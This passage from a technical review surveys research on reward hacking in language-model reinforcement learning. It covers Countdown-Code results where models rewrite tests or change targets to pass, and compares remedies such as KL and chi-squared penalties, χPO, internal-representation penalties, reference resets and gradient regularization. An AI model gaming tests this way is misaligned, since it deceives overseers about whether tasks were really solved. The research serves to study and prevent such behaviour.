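Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied how a reference model comes to contain a hack. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers can check the arithmetic directly, so they know the true reward exactly.

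They first applied GRPO to eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Six got better at the puzzle without learning to hack. The other two learned to hack, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was hacking 60.7% of the time by the end of training, always by changing the target.

They then trained the models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning, as is common practice. They kept only the solutions that passed the test, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these were hacks that o4-mini had written without being asked to. After training on this set, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked before, reached a final hacking rate of 96.3%. It almost always rewrote the test. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to hack.

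Some of these models also lost the ability to solve the puzzle honestly as they learned to hack, which rules out pure filtering. When the reward depends only on passing, the optimal policy produces honest solutions at least as often as the reference does, because e^(1/β) is at least as large as Z. Training had therefore moved away from that optimum, and a penalty strong enough to keep the policy near it should have prevented the loss. This may be the best theoretical argument for using a KL penalty in RLVR. The results in *Countdown-Code* can't test it, because the paper's list of GRPO settings gives no KL coefficient.

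Cleaning the data did work. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked examples, fewer than 200 of 15,599, before the supervised stage and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, the highest true reward of any remedy they tried. The other remedies included penalties on detected hacks and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to hack during training and removes it afterwards.

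The amount of contamination also mattered. A separate test used sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained on the 5% set began hacking latest. Two of the three models also hacked least with that set, while the third eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set.

By contrast, *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, found that models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

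EleutherAI does not report the KL setting, but a supervised experiment points to a difference between the models. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS 20B used other kinds without being asked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. When the prompt asked for exploits, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so the Qwen model could find the hacks but rarely used them otherwise. Qwen 3 8B did learn to hack in *Countdown-Code* after training on o4-mini's examples, so Qwen 3 models do not avoid hacking after every kind of earlier training.

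### Why developers drop the penalty, and why some might keep it

Current practice varies, even within one research group. Golechha and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main document-trained runs, and Hu and colleagues used one in half of their experiments. Li and colleagues say that RLVR often uses little or no KL penalty, and Lambert describes recent recipes similarly.

Long reasoning gives developers one reason to drop the KL penalty, because the penalty adds up over every token while a correct answer is rewarded only once. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and differs from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. At β = 0.02, that subtracts 2 points from the reward, twice what a correct answer adds if it is worth 1 point. The penalty is the same whether that difference comes from a change in style or from learning to check its work.

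A strong penalty also limits improvement on hard problems, where reinforcement learning could help most. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and never hacks it. The optimal policy solves it 69% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 0.3% of the time at β = 0.3. A policy held this close to the reference also produces fewer unfamiliar solutions to learn from during training. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, because the training code no longer has to run the reference model on every response.

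The case for keeping a penalty is strongest when the reference model mostly solves problems honestly and a universal hack is available. Gradient steps could then amplify the hack and displace honest solutions, and a penalty would resist that. But it would have to be much stronger than the values of 0.005 to 0.02 used in the coding experiments, and Li and colleagues' result at β = 0.3 shows how much a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. A direct test on a language model would compare the share of hacks with and without the penalty at the same overall pass rate. Comparing runs after the same number of steps, as a training curve does, can't show whether the penalty improved the mix of solutions or only slowed learning.

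Even a delay is useful to a developer who regularly runs a sample of passing programs through a stricter evaluator, because a hack that spreads slowly leaves more time to notice it. But one clean check partway through training would not be enough. In several of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again, more robustly than before.

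## Do other measures of distance work better?

A KL penalty is weak against rare hacks because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. *Chi-squared divergence* grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − 1

Like KL, it is zero when the two policies are identical. The table compares the two measures for a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt.

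| How often the reference gives that response | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

KL and chi-squared differ most in the heavy-tail example, where the reference policy produces errors above t with probability t⁻³ and the new policy does so with probability 10/t. As t rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but chi-squared grows from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

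Chi-squared also limits the proxy reward under weaker assumptions than KL does. The gain in proxy reward equals the reference policy's average of (π/π_ref − 1)(r − μ), where μ is its average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. This holds whenever σ is finite, as it is for the t⁻³ tail, where a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. Heavier tails can still defeat it. With a tail of t^(−1.5), which has infinite variance, the same construction gains about 30 in proxy reward while chi-squared shrinks to zero.

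### What a chi-squared penalty does to the optimal policy

If the training objective subtracts α times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) (r(y) − λ) / (2α)

or zero where r(y) is below λ, a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Probabilities now rise linearly with reward rather than exponentially. A one-in-a-million hack, which needed a reward advantage of only 13.8 under a KL penalty at β = 1, needs an advantage of about a million to make up half of the outputs under a chi-squared penalty at α = 1.

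In the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one and a one-in-a-thousand hack, no KL coefficient gives a true reward above about 0.43. A chi-squared penalty with α = 0.152 gives 0.97, because the policy writes the good response 98.4% of the time and the hack 1.6%. This policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.2 nats. At the same divergence, the KL-penalized policy writes the hack 23% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.23.

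Chi-squared divergence still does not distinguish harmful changes from stylistic ones. In the earlier examples, it is 1,023 for ten choices of "do not" over "don't" and 999 for always giving a one-in-a-thousand response, however dangerous that response is. The problem gets worse in longer responses, because the probability ratios multiply from token to token. Going from ten wording choices to twenty raises chi-squared to about a million but only doubles KL.

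Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples. In the heavy-tail example at t = 1,000,000, nearly all of the 100 million divergence comes from responses that the new policy produces once in 100,000 samples. A batch of 1,000 responses would contain none of them 99% of the time, and the estimated divergence would then be near zero. The penalty would become enormous only after training sampled such a response.

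### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used chi-squared divergence to derive a guarantee about true reward. They start from how designers choose a proxy. In a traffic simulation, a designer might reward high average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars optimized for speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

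They therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation, ρ, with true reward on the states and actions of a *base policy*, which serves as the reference. This excludes scores that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrow, since it doesn't count a model that pads its answers but has no less true reward than the base policy.

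Let Δr and ΔV be the changes in proxy and true reward relative to the base policy, and let σ_r and σ_V be the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Their Theorem 5.1 is

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ) [Δr/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

This bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. When both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that true reward does not explain. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above, it can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²) to the rise in the proxy. Any further rise must come from an increase in true reward.

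The theorem also suggests how strong the penalty should be. Training should maximize the proxy reward minus σ_r√(1 − ρ²) times the *square root* of chi-squared, so the penalty should be weaker when the proxy is better. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.92 and the coefficient is 0.19. The optimal policy then has a true reward of 0.91, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.81. The policy that hacked 88% of the time under a KL penalty at β = 0.5 has a chi-squared of about 779. The theorem limits the fall in its true reward to 1.11, and the actual fall is 1.09.

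The formula is hard to use because a developer has to know ρ. In this example, the proxy is wrong only about the hack, and a test on 500 responses from the reference policy would miss the hack 61% of the time. When it did, the measured correlation would be exactly 1, so the formula would set the coefficient to zero and remove the penalty. The theorem also does not guarantee improvement by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that true reward has certainly risen if the right-hand side is positive, but that it is difficult in general to guarantee that any policy achieves this.

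### Small changes in action, large changes in state

The theorem measures the distance between *occupancy measures* rather than between the policies' choices of action. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that it visits over time:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ_t γᵗ 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}]

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

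The two kinds of distance can differ greatly when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy chooses insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. One policy in the paper gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its action distributions stayed close to the base policy's, but its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

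A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy lowers every dose by a tenth of the standard deviation of the base policy's doses. If doses are normally distributed, the action KL is only 0.005 nats per step. If 99.9% of any shortfall carries over to the next step, the shortfalls eventually move glucose about 4.5 standard deviations from its usual level. The KL between the two policies' glucose distributions is then 10 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 480 million.

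Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a general lower bound on the improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that answers a prompt once, penalizing the action distribution is equivalent to penalizing the joint distribution of states and actions, because the whole response is a single action and the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

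Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a complex environment, so they estimate the ratio between two of them with a *discriminator*. This is a neural network that learns to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's. With the usual classification loss, its ideal output d(s, a) is the logarithm of μ_π(s, a)/μ_base(s, a). Training alternates between two steps. The discriminator learns from fresh samples of both policies, and PPO then updates the policy on the adjusted reward

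r(s, a) − (k/√χ²) exp(d(s, a))

where k is the penalty's coefficient and the discriminator also supplies the estimate of χ². The estimate is probably least reliable where it matters most, since the base policy supplies few or no examples of the states that a hack reaches.

### What happened in five environments

The team tested the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulations and three other settings. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy ignores the political backlash they cause. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The RLHF test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures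 are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
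| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In RLHF, an ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage. Without a penalty, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, but with KL it rose to 16.81. A chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The extra 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared leads to better chatbots. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

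In the glucose simulation, neither action penalty beat the base policy, while both occupancy penalties came close to training on the true reward. Nearly all of that gain came from measuring occupancy. Occupancy KL reached −48.9, and switching to chi-squared improved the score by only 1.3. In the grid world, switching from KL to chi-squared made most of the difference. The results also depended on whether the occupancy measure included actions. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy, but in the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on states alone scored −10.24, the best of any penalty.

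The team used the true reward to choose each coefficient, which a developer could not do. They report that the chi-squared and occupancy penalties also performed well over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice than a slightly higher peak reward.

### Chi-squared in preference training

Developers can also modify DPO to use chi-squared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) introduce one such version, χPO, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They study the case where developers have only a fixed set of comparisons between the reference policy's responses.

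Such data says little about responses that the reference rarely writes. Huang and colleagues measure how well it covers a policy π by

C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

A low C means good coverage. Ideally, an algorithm would do nearly as well as any policy the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. In reinforcement learning theory, this is called a guarantee based on *single-policy concentrability*. Methods without it may need data that covers every policy they could learn.

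A KL penalty doesn't provide this guarantee because it grows too slowly as C increases. If a reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses can be as large as about ε√C. A penalty of βC exceeds that error once C is large enough, and ε√C − βC is never more than ε²/(4β). The KL divergence is at most ln C, so a KL penalty is at most β ln C, which grows more slowly than ε√C for every β.

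χPO changes one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses β ln(π/π_ref) for each response, χPO uses

β [π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref)]

It also limits how far the two responses in a pair can differ on this measure. The new loss corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL together. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the algebra behind DPO then fails. This happened to the ordinary response in the three-response example. The optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward, whereas a KL penalty allows up to about exp(R/β). The effect resembles a hard cap on the ratio, but is softer.

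An example in the paper has four possible responses and n comparisons. The reference policy produces a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It produces two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The fourth response is also worth 0. The data may contain neither rare response, so the learned reward can easily assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, then for n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the optimal DPO policy produces the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while the χPO policy produces it 0.5% of the time and the safe response 99.4%. Even with the best β for this case, about 0.145, DPO produces the safe response only 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no value of β works for DPO.

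Their main theorem states that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen policy by at most an amount proportional to

√(C log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where C is that policy's coverage, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and δ is the probability that the bound fails. To halve the shortfall, a developer needs four times as many comparisons. The constant in front grows as e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem is more useful for how the shortfall scales than as a numerical promise. It also assumes that the labels reflect true reward through a standard model of noisy choice. It covers errors caused by too little data, but not the systematic kind in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries, where labelers preferred copied sentences. If preferences do not come from an underlying reward at all, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the single-policy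 guarantee.

The experiments are small, and Huang and colleagues call them preliminary. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, ran each setting three times, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
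| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the two methods were indistinguishable. χPO was far better when β was too low or training ran too long, which supports using it where nobody can tune β against true reward. But χPO still overoptimized, and its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes. It also stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same β, so a comparison at equal KL would test whether the shape of the penalty matters or only its strength.

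### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared both belong to a family called *f-divergences*, which average some convex function f of the ratio x = π/π_ref over the reference policy's responses. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analysed much of the family at once. They consider online RLHF, in which the developer collects new comparisons as the policy changes. For suitable f, the optimal policy is

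π(y) = π_ref(y) h(η(r(y) − λ))

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and η is the inverse of the penalty's weight. For KL, h is essentially the exponential function.

The choice of f determines how sensitive the policy is to errors in the reward. Wu and colleagues measure this sensitivity by h′/h, the relative change in a response's probability for a small change in ηr. For KL, it is always 1. For the mixture of chi-squared and KL that they study, it is 1/(1 + 2x), so a response that is already 100 times more likely than under the reference is about 200 times less sensitive to errors than it would be under KL. For forward KL, it is x, so sensitivity increases as a response becomes more likely. This fits the earlier example, where forward KL gave almost no protection against the hack.

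They prove that total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The constant in the bound depends on the largest value of h′/h and is 1 for KL, below 1 for the chi-squared mixture and at least 1 for forward KL. The mixture's improvement over KL may be slight, because the bound uses the largest value, which the mixture reaches for responses that have become rarer.

These results have little bearing on reward hacking. They assume that the true reward is among the reward models the developer is choosing from, so enough comparisons will identify it. They also define regret by the penalized objective, which differs from one f to another. The chi-squared mixture did end with a smaller gap than KL in the only experiment, but that was a simulation with ten possible actions.

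### Measuring distance inside a model

All the measures so far depend on the probabilities of responses. An alternative is to compare responses by how a neural network represents them internally. A change of style that doesn't affect these representations would then add no penalty.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. To try to remove accidental cues such as length, the training loss favours lists that predict people's preferences and penalizes any other information the lists contain.

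The team compared responses before and after reinforcement learning and asked GPT-4 to flag hacks, such as redundant or overly cautious answers. In InfoRM's internal space, only the flagged responses were clear outliers from the reference policy's responses. This held across four language models and 15 datasets, but not in the internal space of a standard reward model.

Their penalty, called IBL, subtracts a multiple of a response's *Mahalanobis distance* from the reference responses:

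√((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

where s is the response's list of numbers, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's lists. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The team also uses the distance for monitoring. They flag any response so far out that fewer than 1% of reference responses should match it, and treat a rising share of flagged responses as a reason to stop training.

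A fair comparison of IBL and KL has to use the same reward model for both. The table gives the results of such comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties left out.

| Model | IBL wins / losses on helpfulness prompts | IBL wins / losses on harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 27.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.6% / 27.5% |

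IBL was much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness but only slightly better on harmlessness. With Qwen 2.5, a standard reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without a penalty on harmlessness prompts, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%. Much of IBL's advantage on helpfulness probably comes from avoiding KL's harm to performance rather than from preventing more hacks. On Llama 2, InfoRM with IBL won only 28.2% of helpfulness comparisons against InfoRM without a penalty, and lost 24.2%.

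IBL also can't detect a hack unless InfoRM represents it as unusual. If InfoRM represents a good and a bad response identically, both receive the same reward and the same penalty.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, instead measure activations inside the policy. They define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and *energy loss* as the input's energy minus the output's. In the final layer, energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, and it rose most for responses that GPT-4 identified as hacks. Their algorithm, EPPO, lowers the reward in proportion to the difference in energy loss between the trained model and the reference on the same prompt.

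With Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses to those from PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and preferred the KL responses in 11%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 46% and 21%. With Mistral 7B, EPPO led by only 36% to 34% on harmlessness. The paper describes the KL penalty as effective at mitigating hacking but restrictive, so its case for EPPO is mainly that the policy can improve more. The team had no gold reward model and relied mostly on GPT-4 to identify hacks and compare responses, although they report over 95% agreement between GPT-4 and people on identifying hacks.

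Their explanation for the link is incomplete. They prove an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. This limit tightens as energy loss rises to a threshold, then loosens again, and they don't establish what happens beyond that point. Energy loss is also a single number, so a policy might learn to hack without changing it. They did not test a policy trained to do so.

### When the reference is the problem

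Each of these methods measures distance from the reference policy's behaviour, so none can correct a fault that the reference already has. The earlier result for pass/fail tests holds for every f-divergence, because the optimal policy still multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. On the hard coding problem, where the reference hacks 1% of the time and solves honestly 0.2% of the time, a chi-squared penalty therefore leaves the share of hacks among passing responses unchanged.

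Laidlaw and colleagues' condition identifies some of these cases. If a hack on that problem has a true reward of −c, the correlation between passing and true reward is positive only when c is below 0.2. When c exceeds 0.2, passing the tests no longer counts as a proxy by their definition, and training starts to lower true reward at every β. Failing their condition is therefore a correct warning sign, but a developer who could measure that correlation would already know that the tests were rewarding hacks.

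Penalising rare outputs more heavily can even favour the hack. A policy that always solves the problem honestly has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, compared with 4.6 for one that always hacks, so its penalty is a third larger. Under chi-squared divergence, the values are 499 and 99, which makes the honest policy's penalty five times as large.

Distances measured inside a model depend on the reference in the same way. If many of the reference's own summaries contain copied sentences, copying would not stand out from the average, so a Mahalanobis penalty would do little to discourage it.

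Staying near the reference can also prevent improvement that the designers want. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty of any kind raised true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, but training on the true reward reached −2.65. The penalties prevented the hack, but even the best one achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

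## Does it help to move the reference model or to avoid sharp reward peaks?

Developers can loosen the KL constraint by updating the reference model during training. In a *reference reset*, the training code periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but the policy can keep moving further from the original model.

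### What resets do in theory

Call the original model π₀, and suppose that each round of training between resets reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After i rounds,

π_i(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(i r(y)/β)

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. So in theory, resets only weaken the penalty, and enough of them remove it.

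The table applies the formula to the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one and a one-in-a-thousand hack, using β = 2.

| Round | Hack's share | True reward | KL from current reference | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 47.0% | −0.12 | 0.51 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 88.3% | −0.79 | 0.38 | 5.79 |

In each round, the policy stays within 0.51 nats of its current reference model, but by the fourth round it hacks the reward 88% of the time. Developers who reset the reference model should therefore also keep measuring KL from the original model.

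### Where the idea came from

Elastic Reset, from 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it keeps a running average of the policy's weights. It periodically replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the original model. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs on reasoning tasks, resets the reference when the reward stops rising. Its developers did this because they had found that the KL term could grow until it dominated the loss and slowed learning. They were not trying to prevent reward hacking.

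*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, a method meant to reduce overoptimization. It either copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals or blends a fraction of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. In DPO, a preference pair has less influence on training once the policy favors the preferred response more strongly than the reference does. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard to reverse an early fall in the probability of good responses. Copying the policy into the reference returns the difference between them to zero, so the pair regains its full influence.

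TR-DPO reduced the probability of sequences outside the data in the toy problem where Rafailov and colleagues had seen DPO increase it. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges responses to difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with TR-DPO had a win rate 9.5 percentage points higher than one trained with DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report better quality ratings than DPO at the same KL from the original model, which a weaker penalty alone would not explain.

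### Resets against a tuned penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label the training pairs and judge the results. They reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives win rates against reference summaries.

| Model | Supervised only | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
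| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model made a large difference to GRPO for three of the four models and no difference for the largest Qwen model. It had almost no effect on DPO, so the gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported did not carry over to this setup.

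A poor choice of β doesn't explain the GRPO result. The team tried six values from 0.03 to 0.08 for Pythia 1B with a fixed reference, and resets gave higher gold scores than any of them at the same KL from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result, by contrast, the gold score depended only on the KL reached. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resets did. The team also compared β = 0.3 with resets to β = 0.06 without them, which should lead to the same policy after five rounds. At about that point, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

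Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how the gradient changes within each round. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses falls with it. The next round therefore starts from a region where the reward model is more accurate. Consistent with this explanation, rounds with more steps gave better results, though they also took more computation.

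The training code suggests another possible explanation, which the paper does not discuss. The team put the TRL library's standard KL estimate in the loss, so the penalty was probably closer to forward KL than to reverse KL. The β/i formula does not hold for forward KL. In the three-response example, a single run with forward KL at β = 2 leads to the hack 57% of the time, but six rounds at β = 12 lead to it only 1.8% of the time. With reverse KL, both procedures give 1.0%. The two directions are nearly equal when policies are close together, so a strong penalty with frequent resets makes forward KL behave like reverse KL. Resets may therefore have helped by compensating for a weak version of the penalty. Repeating the experiment with the penalty in the reward, where its gradient is correct, would test this.

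Resets can also make optimization easier, but this can do harm when the reward is wrong. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training makes that response exponentially rare before recovering it, even though the average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty to the original model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit the final improvement is also too weak to stop the early loss. A strong penalty with resets avoids the problem. If training solves each round accurately enough, the policy gives the best response at least half as often as the original model did on most prompts, throughout training.

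"Best" here means highest-scoring under the training reward. If that response is a hack, the guarantee preserves the model's ability to find it. Easier optimization also doesn't explain the results on Reddit summaries, where the proxy rewards were similar but the gold rewards differed.

### How gradient regularization works

If resets help by leading the policy to places where the gradient is small, developers could aim for such places directly and drop the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues call this *gradient regularization* and argue that hacks are often at sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response would lose most of the reward. For example, a judge model might accept a wrong answer only when it has a particular odd format.

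Let P(φ) be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters φ. Gradient regularization maximizes

P(φ) − (γ/2) ‖∇P(φ)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖∇P‖ is the length of the gradient. Differentiating the penalty directly would require second derivatives of a large network, so the team approximates it with two ordinary gradients. The code samples a batch of responses and computes the gradient g. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, to φ − εg, and computes a second gradient g′ on the same responses. Finally, it restores the original parameters and updates them in the direction

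g − (γ/ε)(g − g′)

When γ equals ε, as in the team's math experiments, this is g′, so the update uses the gradient computed at a slightly worse version of the model. The extra computation is small. In one setup, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

With a single parameter, the update is approximately g(1 − γP″), where g is the gradient and P″ is the rate at which the slope is steepening. If γ is 0.01, the penalty slows the policy by only 1% on a gentle hill where P″ = 1. At the foot of a sharp peak, where P″ exceeds 100, the update changes sign and the policy moves away from the peak. Near the top, the slope is levelling off, so P″ is negative and the penalty speeds up the climb. At the top, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, however sharp the peak. The method can therefore keep a policy from starting to climb a sharp peak,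 but it does little to move a policy that is already at the top.

### What the theory assumes

The theoretical case for penalizing the gradient starts from a finding in supervised learning that this favours flat optima, where small changes in the parameters barely affect performance. Ackermann and colleagues show, under their assumptions, that a policy at a flat optimum rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, the proxy must be wrong about at least one response in any such pair.

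They turn this into a lower bound on the proxy's error. Let p be the probability that two sampled responses are within distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. If true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, the proxy's excess loss on preference pairs is at least

2 [s(K) − s(Lδ)]² p

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and K is larger than Lδ. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and p = 10%, the bound is 0.013, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing at random. It works in only one direction. Sharp jumps imply that the proxy is wrong, but their absence does not imply that it is right.

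The proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space and assumes the policy samples from a bell curve around an average response. Language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. The assumption about true reward is especially doubtful in math, where two solutions can differ by one digit and only one is correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and rely on experiments to address them.

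### Comparisons with the KL penalty

The team used the AlpacaFarm dataset and Qwen 2.5 models for a test on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure agreement with that model's preferences.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
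| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every model size, but resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the two larger models. Gradient regularization's lead at 3 billion parameters is the most striking result, but the team tried only two values of β and one of γ when tuning for it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team repeated the whole process twice more, including training new reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but resets beat both in the run with the most accurate reward model, scoring 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularization.

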